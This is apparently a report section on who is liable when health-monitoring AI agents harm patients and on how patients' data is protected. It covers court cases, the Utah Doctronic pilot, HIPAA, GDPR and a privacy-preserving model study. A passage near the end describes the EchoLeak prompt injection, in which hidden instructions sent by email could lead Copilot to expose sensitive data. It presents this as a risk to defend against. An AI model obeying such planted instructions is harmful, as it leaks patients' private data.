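Courts have disagreed about whether product liability law covers software and published information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected claims from two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, because the information in a book is not a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims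 over a chatbot proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

The diet agent's vendor would call its salt advice information, like a page from the mushroom guide. The patient would answer that the design was defective, because the software recommended potassium to a particular person without checking her medicines. The patient's description seems closer to what went wrong, though a court might not agree.

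*Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) draws on 51 US cases about physical injuries involving software, largely conventional software because cases about AI were rare. These cases can show how judges reason about defects and reliance, but conventional software follows fixed instructions, so its errors are easier to trace than a language model's.

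How easily a patient can sue an agent's manufacturer also depends on how the FDA authorized the agent. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that federal law does not generally block state claims about devices cleared through the 510(k) process, the more common route. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal law does block many state claims about devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. A patient could therefore find it harder to sue over an agent that passed the stricter review than over one that was cleared through 510(k).

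Vendors can also use the learned intermediary rule, under which a manufacturer usually meets its duty to warn by warning the physician. The rule makes sense for a drug that a physician chooses, but it fits poorly when an agent advises a patient directly.

Under a California law in force since January 2026, those who develop, modify or use AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they were careful or that something else caused the injury.

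### Contracts and insurance

The contract between a hospital and a vendor decides which of them finally pays. It often includes an indemnity, which is a promise by one side to cover the other's losses, and a cap on what the vendor can owe. Suppose a patient sues only the hospital and wins $3 million. If the vendor's liability is capped at one year's fees, or $150,000, the hospital and its insurer pay the other $2.85 million, even if the agent caused the whole injury.

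The patient has not signed that contract, so the cap doesn't limit her claim against either company. A vendor may try to limit her claim through terms of use that she accepts on her phone, but US courts are often sceptical of such waivers in medical care. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's supreme court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital had required at admission.

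An indemnity is worth only what the vendor can pay, which for a start-up may be very little. A hospital should therefore ask for proof of the vendor's insurance and read the exclusions. It also needs its own malpractice insurer to confirm that its policy covers actions an agent takes without approval, since a policy written for clinicians' mistakes may not clearly include them.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

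Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, software is a product, whether a company sells it on a disc or runs it online. US courts are divided on this question. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and EU countries must have it in national law by that date. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification, which might include switching to a new language model, can bring them under the new ones.

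A patient must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. Several rules make that easier.

| Rule | Effect in the potassium case |
|---|---|
| Commercial software is a product | Covers the diet agent even if it is not a medical device |
| A court can order disclosure once a claim is plausible | The vendor may have to hand over test results and logs |
| The court presumes a defect if the maker withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, breaks a relevant mandatory safety rule, or sells a product that obviously malfunctions | A missing safety check required by law could be enough |
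| The court presumes causation if the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect | High potassium is a typical result of unsafe potassium advice |
| Another party's fault does not reduce what the maker owes the patient | The vendor can't pay less because a nurse ignored an alert |
| Terms of use can't exclude liability | The patient's click on "accept" doesn't matter |

If a case is so complex that the patient faces excessive difficulty proving it even after disclosure, she only needs to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court will presume it. The maker can rebut any presumption. This rule could greatly help patients in cases involving language models, whose errors even experts may struggle to explain.

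Courts must also consider how a product is likely to interact with others used alongside it. This makes it harder for a vendor that sells a diet agent for use with other agents to deny responsibility for harm the combination causes. If a product is meant to prevent harm, courts also take into account any failure to do so. That matters for an agent meant to detect deterioration, but no agent detects every case, so one missed patient should not be enough to prove a defect.

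The model developer can be liable as the maker of a component, but only if a defect in the component made the whole product defective. Free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a vendor that builds such a model into a commercial agent remains liable for the agent.

The directive does not treat mere information as a product. The EU's top court had taken the same view in *Krone* (2021), a case about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. An agent that tailors advice to one patient is much more like software in use than a newspaper column, but lawyers will probably dispute whether its advice counts as mere information.

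The directive mostly does not cover hospitals and clinicians, because they provide services, so claims against them depend on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law for such claims, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presumed a link between a defendant's fault and the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. As a result, an injured patient in the EU may have an easier claim against the company that built the agent than against the hospital that misused it.

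Great Britain still has its own Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the old European rules and defines a product as goods or electricity. It is uncertain whether this definition includes software supplied online. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began reviewing the Act in 2025.

### Data that arrives when nobody is watching

A patient who sends a clinic three readings a day gives it about 1,100 chances a year to notice a problem, compared with four for a patient who sees her doctor every three months. Ajagbe points out that a clinic could in principle have acted on every item it collected. After an injury, a lawyer can search those items for a warning sign.

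A clinic that offers monitoring has to carry it out with reasonable care, but receiving data doesn't make it liable for everything in that data. What counts as reasonable depends on the patient's risk, the clinic's resources and what it promised. But according to Ajagbe, the professions have no agreed standards for how thoroughly to review such data or how fast to respond. Rural clinicians in the interviews he cites were keen on monitoring but worried about their legal exposure when they were short-staffed and nights were not reliably covered.

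Suppose the 74-year-old reports weak legs on Saturday evening and nobody reads the message until Monday. The clinic has a reasonable defence if it had clearly told her that staff read messages only on weekdays and that she should call emergency services about new symptoms. The defence is much weaker if the agent replied "Thank you, your care team will look at this", because she may have stayed at home as a result.

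Even with a notice about opening hours, a clinic may be negligent in how it designed its service if it enrols patients likely to deteriorate within days and then leaves their readings unread every weekend. US courts also often admit a hospital's own policies as evidence of what care it should have given. A claimant could therefore use a 60-minute deadline for emergencies as evidence against a hospital that lacked the staff to meet it.

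AI triage makes responsibility even harder to assign. If an agent ranks a true warning low and a nurse never reaches it, Ajagbe sees responsibility spread among the developer that trained the model, the institution that configured it and the clinician who trusted the ranking. Clinics might respond by collecting less data, which would be bad for patients if monitoring helps them. Agreed response times for each type of alert would be a better remedy, because clinics would know what duty to staff for and courts could judge them against it.

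### Utah: responsibility settled in advance

Utah has tried to assign responsibility before anyone is harmed. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement of certain state rules for a company that tests an AI product under supervision. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions, and the service began in January 2026.

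The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) describes Doctronic's multi-agent system, which checks a patient's identity and prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent laboratory tests, and sends the renewal to a pharmacy. It can't start a drug or change a dose, so it could not have raised the 74-year-old's spironolactone dose from 25 to 50 mg. It might later have renewed the 50 mg dose, though, because spironolactone was among the 192 drugs on the original list. The system asks about medicines and supplements, but she might not think of a salt substitute as either.

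Under the agreement:

- Doctronic is fully responsible for monitoring and operating its system.
- Injured patients keep every legal claim they would otherwise have against the company.
- Doctronic must cover the state agencies' losses if someone makes a claim against them.
- The licensing division won't take action against a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber, and who has no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

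The last term separates professional accountability from compensation. The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a named physician is responsible for every prescription and that the licensing standards for physicians are "untouched". Both claims are hard to reconcile with the agreement. A patient could still sue the named physician, but she might struggle to prove negligence by someone who never saw her case. She would probably bring her claim against the company instead.

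Insurance is also unsettled. In its answers, the state says companies must insure themselves against AI-related malpractice or set aside their own funds, and may not broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use. The October 2025 agreement with Doctronic has no insurance clause, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company has a malpractice policy covering its AI. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told IT Brief UK that whether or not the AI causes a patient's problem, "we will take the risk". His remark is not an indemnity, so a patient's protection would depend on the policy's limits and exclusions. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that this insurance may influence how courts and regulators later assign responsibility.

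Doctronic's safety record is harder to judge than its headline figure implies. According to Fortune, the company says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. In the proposal attached to the agreement, that figure is the rate at which treatment plans agreed across 500 urgent-care consultations. It does not measure renewals, and the leading diagnosis matched in only 81% of the same cases.

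Utah planned to reduce human review of prescription renewals in stages. Physicians would check the first 250 patients' renewals before these reached a pharmacy, review the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then sample 5 to 10% each month. The state later tightened the first stage to 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs. Once sampling begins, a harmful renewal has at most a 10% chance of review unless somebody complains, so compensation will depend largely on patients realising the renewal harmed them.

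After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit, according to its page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A clinician was still authorising every request at that point, and physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July (ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)). The early results are therefore weak evidence of how the arrangement would work without that review, and they don't show who would pay if an error harmed a patient.

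Physicians objected to how Utah introduced the programme. In March, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked for it to be halted, and the board's chair said they had learned of it from the news. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and preserve physician oversight. The state has since had Doctronic revise its terms to clarify liability, according to slides from the State of Utah.

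Utah has kept expanding the scheme. A second agreement, with Legion Health, covers psychiatric drugs and also leaves patients' legal remedies intact. In October the state approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

On 24 November, Utah published a draft of a permanent law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft distinguishes systems that wait for a clinician's decision, systems that act first under an approved protocol, and systems that diagnose or treat without meaningful review. A review counts as meaningful only if a licensed clinician assesses the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. The company would be held accountable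 as a health care provider and would have no protection from malpractice claims. If Utah adopts the draft, a patient harmed by an autonomous agent would have a clear defendant, which the current agreements only partly provide.

### Who should pay?

**Clinicians** are traditionally held accountable. They have licences and insurance, and the prospect of a claim gives them a reason to check an agent's work. But a physician who approves thousands of draft orders a year will let some wrong ones through, and each goes out under that physician's name. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. Defenders of clinician responsibility can reply that the law should hold clinicians responsible only when they had enough time and information to review the order and the power to refuse it. That is fair, but it leaves open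 who should compensate the patient when those conditions were not met.

Holding the **organisation that deploys the agent** liable would give the patient one obvious defendant. The hospital chooses the agents, combines them and decides how many nurses respond. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), holding the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares and rejecting the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. French law already goes further for public hospitals, which can be liable for defective equipment even when they are not at fault. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a case about a heated mattress that burned a boy during surgery, the EU's top court held that the old product directive allowed such liability.

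A small clinic may object that it can't inspect or repair a vendor's model, and that the risk of liability could stop it from offering monitoring. But it can refuse to buy from vendors that won't indemnify it, and clinics can negotiate or insure themselves as a group. Their bargaining power is limited, so lawmakers might also need to restrict the liability caps in vendors' contracts.

**Strict liability for manufacturers** puts the cost on the companies best able to improve the product. A US Senate bill introduced in September 2025, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. But even a good monitor misses some patients. The vendor of an agent that catches 90 of 100 deteriorations could face ten lawsuits and get no credit for the 90 it caught, while a company that monitors nobody faces none. Strict liability normally requires a defect, so the vendor would not owe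 compensation for every miss. However, arguing over which misses resulted from a defect would bring back much of the expense of a negligence case.

**No-fault compensation** avoids that argument. New Zealand compensates many injuries caused by treatment without asking who was careless, and Sweden compensates many avoidable ones. A fund for monitoring agents could charge vendors a levy. For illustration, if 100,000 patients had ten serious injuries a year, with an average payment of $500,000 and another 10% for administration, the levy would be $55 per patient per year. Nobody knows the actual injury rate. Critics worry that vendors would have less reason to prevent harm if they paid the same levy regardless of their record. The fund could charge higher rates to vendors with more injuries, and regulators and licensing boards could still investigate. The fund would also need rules for deciding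 whether an agent caused an injury, which is difficult when patients are already very ill.

In the 74-year-old's case, making the hospital pay first and letting it recover money from the vendors would probably work best. The hospital is the only party that could have seen all three agents' work, and it already has insurance and a duty to explain what happened. A no-fault fund would be more attractive if many injuries had no identifiable cause other than the interaction of several agents.

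## How is patients' data protected?

In the United States, the rules protecting a patient's data depend largely on who holds it. Hospitals and the companies that work for them must follow HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. An app the patient chose usually comes under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state law instead. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both. Using several agents makes privacy harder to protect, because more companies hold the data and the agents can combine it to infer things the patient never told anyone.

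### Where one patient's data goes

Suppose the hospital gave the 74-year-old with heart failure a connected scale and a pill dispenser. She also keeps a food log in an app she found herself, and lets the hospital's diet agent read it. Each morning her weight goes from the scale's maker to the recovery agent's vendor. The vendor's software sends the reading and parts of her record to another company's language model, then writes the result into the hospital record.

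| Data | Who holds it | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight and pill times | Device makers, working for the hospital | HIPAA | GDPR |
| Food log in the app | App company | FTC rules and state law | GDPR |
| What the agents read and write | Agent vendors, working for the hospital | HIPAA | GDPR |
| Text sent to the language model | Model developer, working for a vendor | HIPAA, if it can identify her | GDPR |
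| Hospital record | Hospital | HIPAA | GDPR |

Under HIPAA, the hospital is a covered entity, and the companies that handle identifiable data for it are business associates. A contract must limit what each business associate does with the data. A model developer that receives identifiable data from a vendor normally becomes a business associate too, so the vendor needs such a contract with the developer. Sending a patient's identifiable readings to the model without that contract breaks the law, even if no data leaks.

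HIPAA protects the copy of the patient's food log that the diet agent brings into the hospital's systems, but not the copy that stays with the app company, which falls under different laws.

### Outside HIPAA

A new federal rule will make it easier for patients to move their records out of HIPAA's protection. Hospitals will have to send a patient's electronic record to a personal health app for free if they can readily do so. They will have 15 days to answer a request, down from 30, with one possible extension. The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027 and hospitals must comply by 19 July, according to *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (Hellman, 2026).

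These are apps that consumers direct and that no covered entity or business associate manages (Pennic, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, 2026). One technology company can offer both this kind of app and products for hospitals (Health Data Management, *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps*, 2026), so the 74-year-old can't tell from a company's name which law protects her. Sending her medicine list to the food app could be worthwhile, since the app might then warn her about potassium salt, but it would also put a copy of her medical history outside HIPAA.

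The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers many of these apps. The FTC's *Statement of the Commission on Breaches by Health Apps* (2021) explains that an app is covered if it can draw information from several sources, such as the user's own entries and a fitness tracker. The company must tell its users and the FTC about a breach. Sharing health data without the user's authorisation counts as a breach, even without a hacker.

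The FTC first enforced the Health Breach Notification Rule against GoodRx, a telehealth and drug discount company, for failing to tell users that it had disclosed their health data to advertising companies. The proposed order included a $1.5 million penalty (IAPP, *FTC proposes $1.5M fine for violation of Health Breach Notification Rule*). Another proposed order would require Cerebral, also a telehealth company, to pay more than $7 million over similar disclosures and other alleged violations (Inside Privacy, *FTC Announces Health Privacy Enforcement Action Against Telehealth Company Cerebral*).

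On 29 July 2026 the FTC, California and Utah sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers. The FTC alleges that the company gave Meta and Snap lists of certain customers despite promising to protect their privacy. The regulators relied on general consumer protection law instead of a health privacy statute, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC and State Enforcement Action Highlights Expanding Privacy Risks for Digital Health* (2026). Consumer protection law can apply to companies that HIPAA doesn't cover, but a deception claim depends on what the company told its customers.

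Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, requires consent to collect health data beyond what the requested service needs, and separate consent to share it. Selling the data requires a signed authorisation. The act also covers health information that a company infers from other data and, unlike HIPAA, it lets consumers sue. It exempts data that HIPAA already protects, so in Washington the 74-year-old might have stronger rights against her food app than against her hospital.

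### Security rules and a breach at iRhythm

HIPAA's Security Rule sets out how hospitals and business associates must protect electronic records. The government last changed it in 2013. Some of its measures, including encryption, are "addressable", which means that an organisation can use a reasonable alternative if it documents why. A proposal from January 2025 would end that flexibility and require:

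- encryption and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password)
- an inventory of technology and a map of the network
- a test attack on the systems every year
- written verification every year that business associates have certain safeguards

None of this is in force. According to Higgins and Hafkey's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026), the government now classes the proposal as a "long-term action" and has moved the projected final decision from May 2026 to July 2027. Makers of record software have also objected to some of the wording. In *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), the EHR Association criticizes the proposal for requiring encryption to follow "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. Hospitals can put the same requirements in their contracts with agent vendors without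 waiting for the rule.

iRhythm, the heart monitor company that the FDA warned in 2023, had a large breach in June 2026. Hackers used social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access, to enter business applications that other companies hosted for iRhythm. Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of thousands impacted by data breach at biosensor firm iRhythm*, reports that they had access from 3 to 8 June and downloaded names, addresses, birth dates, insurance numbers, dates of service and device serial numbers. A filing with the US health department (HHS) puts the number of people affected at 8.2 million, according to OffSeq's *HHS Filing Puts iRhythm Data Breach Toll at 8.2 Million* (2026).

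The company said the attack did not affect its clinical systems or devices. But a list of people who have worn a heart monitor is health information even if it includes no heart readings. A hospital that checks only an agent's security would overlook the billing and customer service software around it, which may hold data on the same patients.

HIPAA requires an organisation to notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering a breach. iRhythm began filing notices with states in October, about four months after the intrusion, and said it had notified people once it had verified the scope. Until a notice arrives, patients have no reason to watch for someone using their insurance numbers.

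Breaches this large are unusual, but others have occurred. HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* counts 663 breaches in 2024 that each affected at least 500 people. Together they affected about 243 million people, roughly 192 million of them in a single hacking incident. The other 662 affected an average of about 77,000 people each.

### European rules

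GDPR places health data in a special category that organisations may not use unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and providing health care, so a hospital can usually monitor a patient without relying on her consent. The hospital decides why and how to use the data and carries the main responsibility. The agent vendor and the model developer normally act on its instructions under contract. If the model runs outside the EU, the hospital also needs a legal basis for transferring data there.

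A hospital that monitors many patients must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts. The assessment must explain what the hospital will do with the data, why it needs to, what the risks are, and how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the hospital must consult the national data protection authority. The 74-year-old's hospital should assess her three agents together, because separate assessments could miss what their combined data reveals.

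GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When such a decision uses health data, the organisation needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. It also needs suitable safeguards, such as a way to have a human reconsider the decision. An agent that raised her spironolactone dose by itself would probably come under this rule. It is less clear whether the rule would cover an agent that dismissed a weight reading, although a wrong dismissal could put her in hospital.

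A decision can still fall under the GDPR's rule on automated decisions when a human signs off on it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's top court held that a company made an automated decision by producing a credit score, because lenders relied heavily on the score. A patient could make the same argument about an agent's urgency ranking if nurses almost never depart from it. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on automated decisions in general but kept tight limits for health data.

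The European Health Data Space, an EU law in force since March 2025, adds rules for sharing health records. From March 2029, patients will be able to get their patient summaries and prescriptions electronically and see who has opened their data. Test results, images and discharge reports follow in 2031.

The same law will let researchers, companies and public bodies apply to use health data for purposes such as research and training algorithms. They will have to work in a secure environment, and they may not use the data for advertising or to set a person's insurance premium. The law covers data from medical devices, so the 74-year-old's weight readings could eventually help test other monitoring agents. She will be able to opt out of this reuse, generally without giving a reason.

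### What several agents add

Each extra company that holds a patient's data gives attackers another way to reach it. If each company has an independent 1% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is about 3% for one vendor with two subcontractors and about 9% for three such vendors (nine companies).

Agents also create weaknesses that ordinary databases lack. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, point to agents' memories and the credentials they use to open other systems. They also describe EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could email hidden instructions that might make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. A patient's uploaded document could carry similar instructions into a monitoring agent. An agent that reads outside documents should therefore not be able to send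 data to new recipients.

Data can also leak between agents. Tests that check only the final message to a patient or nurse miss what agents write to one another and store in shared memory.

**Combined data** can reveal more than any single source. Missed breakfasts in the food log, late pills and unsteady movement at night might together suggest that the 74-year-old is drinking heavily. They might also mean she has an infection or her blood pressure drug is making her dizzy. If 5% of patients drink heavily, and an agent flags 80% of them and 10% of the others, only about 30% of the patients it flags are heavy drinkers. A false note about alcohol could affect her treatment for years.

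EU law protects what an agent infers about a patient much as it protects information the patient gives directly. In the United States, HIPAA covers an inference once it is in the patient's hospital record. The stricter federal rules on addiction records apply to treatment programmes, so they wouldn't cover a monitoring agent's guess. A hospital could forbid agents to record guesses about alcohol, mental health or other sensitive matters, and have a nurse ask the patient about what the agent noticed, such as missed breakfasts.

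Monitoring may collect data about **relatives** without their consent. A voice agent may record the patient's daughter in the background, and a movement sensor can't always distinguish the patient from someone else who gets up at night. Several US states require everyone in a private conversation to consent to a recording. GDPR gives the daughter rights over her own data, but HIPAA treats details about her in the patient's record as the patient's information. The safest approach is to delete background speech quickly and keep relatives' health problems out of the notes unless they affect the patient's care.

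**Consent** is hard to obtain properly because nobody can list every future use of the data. The 74-year-old might agree in March to have her weight monitored. In June the vendor might start analysing her voice for breathlessness, and in September the orchestrator might start combining her calls with her food log. Her signature from March is little evidence that she wants either. Asking her about every software update would only teach her to click "accept". A reasonable compromise is to ask again when a change reveals a new kind of fact about her or sends data to a new recipient, and to let her refuse one agent without losing the others.

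### Collecting little data, or keeping full records

Privacy law favours collecting only the data an organisation needs and deleting it when the need ends. But safety reviewers want to know everything an agent saw, because they can't tell in advance which detail will explain an error. If the vendor had deleted the message about the salt substitute, people might never have worked out why the patient's potassium rose.

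Full logs grow quickly. Sentinel made about ten lookups per reading, so a patient who sends three readings a day would generate around 11,000 lookups a year. A log that copied the text of each lookup would become a second medical record, perhaps with weaker protection than the original.

One remedy is to log a reference, such as "potassium result of 3 May, version 2", instead of copying the result. This works only if the hospital record keeps old versions. The log has to store the agent's own messages in full because no other copy exists. Qi and colleagues recommend removing personal details from logs where necessary. That works for names and addresses, but automatic removal could also delete the remark that the patient's daughter bought the salt.

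The hospital can also keep different kinds of material for different lengths of time. The periods below are only examples, because national and state laws set minimum retention periods for some records.

| Material | Keep for | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Call audio and background sound | 30 days | Staff investigating a fault |
| Full text of what the agent read and wrote | 12 months | Safety reviewers |
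| Each decision, with its sources, model version and approver | As long as the medical record | Clinicians and safety reviewers |
| Everything about a suspected incident | Until the review and any legal claim end | Reviewers and lawyers |

The main risk is an error that nobody suspects for more than a year. The hospital could reduce that risk by keeping the full text for a random sample of patients for longer, with their names replaced by codes. It would lose some evidence about the other patients, but a breach would expose much less than if the hospital kept everyone's full text for that long.

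### Giving each agent only what it needs

Limiting an agent's access to what its task requires is a standard security measure, usually called least privilege. If an attacker takes over the diet agent, they get the records of her meals but not her whole history. Limiting access too much, however, leads to accidents like the one with the salt substitute.

The agents can avoid both problems by exchanging short answers instead of records.

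| Agent | Full access | Short answers from other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | Medicines, laboratory results, blood pressure | Does she use a salt substitute? |
| Diet | Food log, dietary limits | Are potassium products safe for her? |
| Recovery | Weight, oxygen, symptoms, appointments | Has a dose changed in the past two weeks? |

The diet agent then learns that potassium is unsafe for her without seeing her medicine list. But someone has to write each question in advance, and a new danger may require a question that nobody wrote. The agent or clinician who checks her care as a whole still needs broad access. The hospital should protect that reviewer's account most strictly, for example with credentials that expire after each task and an alarm if the reviewer opens records of patients they don't follow.

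### Asking a stronger model without identifying the patient

A hospital can keep patient records from outside companies by running a language model on its own computers. These local models are often weaker than the best remote ones, so the hospital can compromise by having the local model handle the case and send only filtered questions to a stronger remote model.

Removing the name from those questions isn't enough, because the other details can still identify the patient. Suppose a register has 200,000 patients, about 100,000 of them women. If one in 60 of the women is exactly 74, one in 20 of those has heart failure, and one in 40 of the women who meet both conditions weighs 72 kg, about two patients fit the full description. The description "an older woman with heart failure" would fit many more.

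In *PrivMeSA*, released in September 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a local model to ask for help while revealing as little as possible. The model first checks a store of lessons from earlier consultations. If none fits, it can consult three remote specialist agents. They may ask for more information, which the local model can refuse to give. Training rewarded it for correct answers, for withholding personal details, and for sending information that still matched many patients. The researchers scored everything sent during a visit together, because facts that are harmless separately can identify someone when combined.

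They tested it on emergency department records from 100 patients, each with 3 to 10 visits, and added invented personal details such as employers and home addresses. The system had to predict the diagnosis, whether the patient would go home, and whether an admitted patient would have a procedure. Another model then acted as an attacker and searched a register of 205,504 patients for people who matched the messages. The table gives the results with Gemma 4 12B as the local model.

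| System | Average accuracy | Visits that leaked a personal detail | Patients narrowed to ten or fewer, all visits combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model told to protect privacy | 56.4% | 94.3% | 92% |
| PAPILLON, which rewrites each message | 52.6% | 21.2% | 8% |
| PrivMeSA before training | 55.4% | 90.3% | 90% |
| PrivMeSA | 59.2% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Trained local model that asks nobody | 56.2% | None | None |
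| Remote model with the full record | 62.3% | Sees everything | Sees everything |

Training raised accuracy even more for a smaller local model, Granite 4.2 8B, from 42.5% with privacy instructions alone to 58.3%. The share of visits that leaked a personal detail fell from 98.0% to 0.2%.

Instructions alone failed badly, mainly because the local model answered when a specialist asked about the patient's job or family. A version trained against specialists who never asked such questions still leaked details in 81% of visits. A hospital should therefore test any privacy filter with a remote model that keeps asking for more information.

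Consulting the specialists improved accuracy only modestly. Overall, PrivMeSA was just three percentage points more accurate than a trained local model that sent no data out, and part of that gap could be chance in a test this size. The specialists helped most with diagnosis, where accuracy rose from 30.5% to 38.0%. For simpler monitoring tasks, a hospital might do nearly as well with a trained local model alone. PrivMeSA's store of lessons can also reduce what it sends. In a longer test on 200 patients, starting with an empty store and adding to it after each visit cut messages to the specialists by 15% without lowering accuracy.

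The privacy results are strong but not a guarantee. None of the 100 patients was identifiable, but the true rate could still be about 3%, and a different attacker might do better. Wang and colleagues also assumed that the local system was secure. Home monitoring would be a harder test, because a patient who sends readings every day gives an attacker far more data to combine than one with ten hospital visits. For the 74-year-old, the local model might send a question about what to check in an older adult with new weakness who takes a potassium-sparing diuretic. The question could leave out her name, exact age and weight that morning, and the answer could still show that she needs a blood test.
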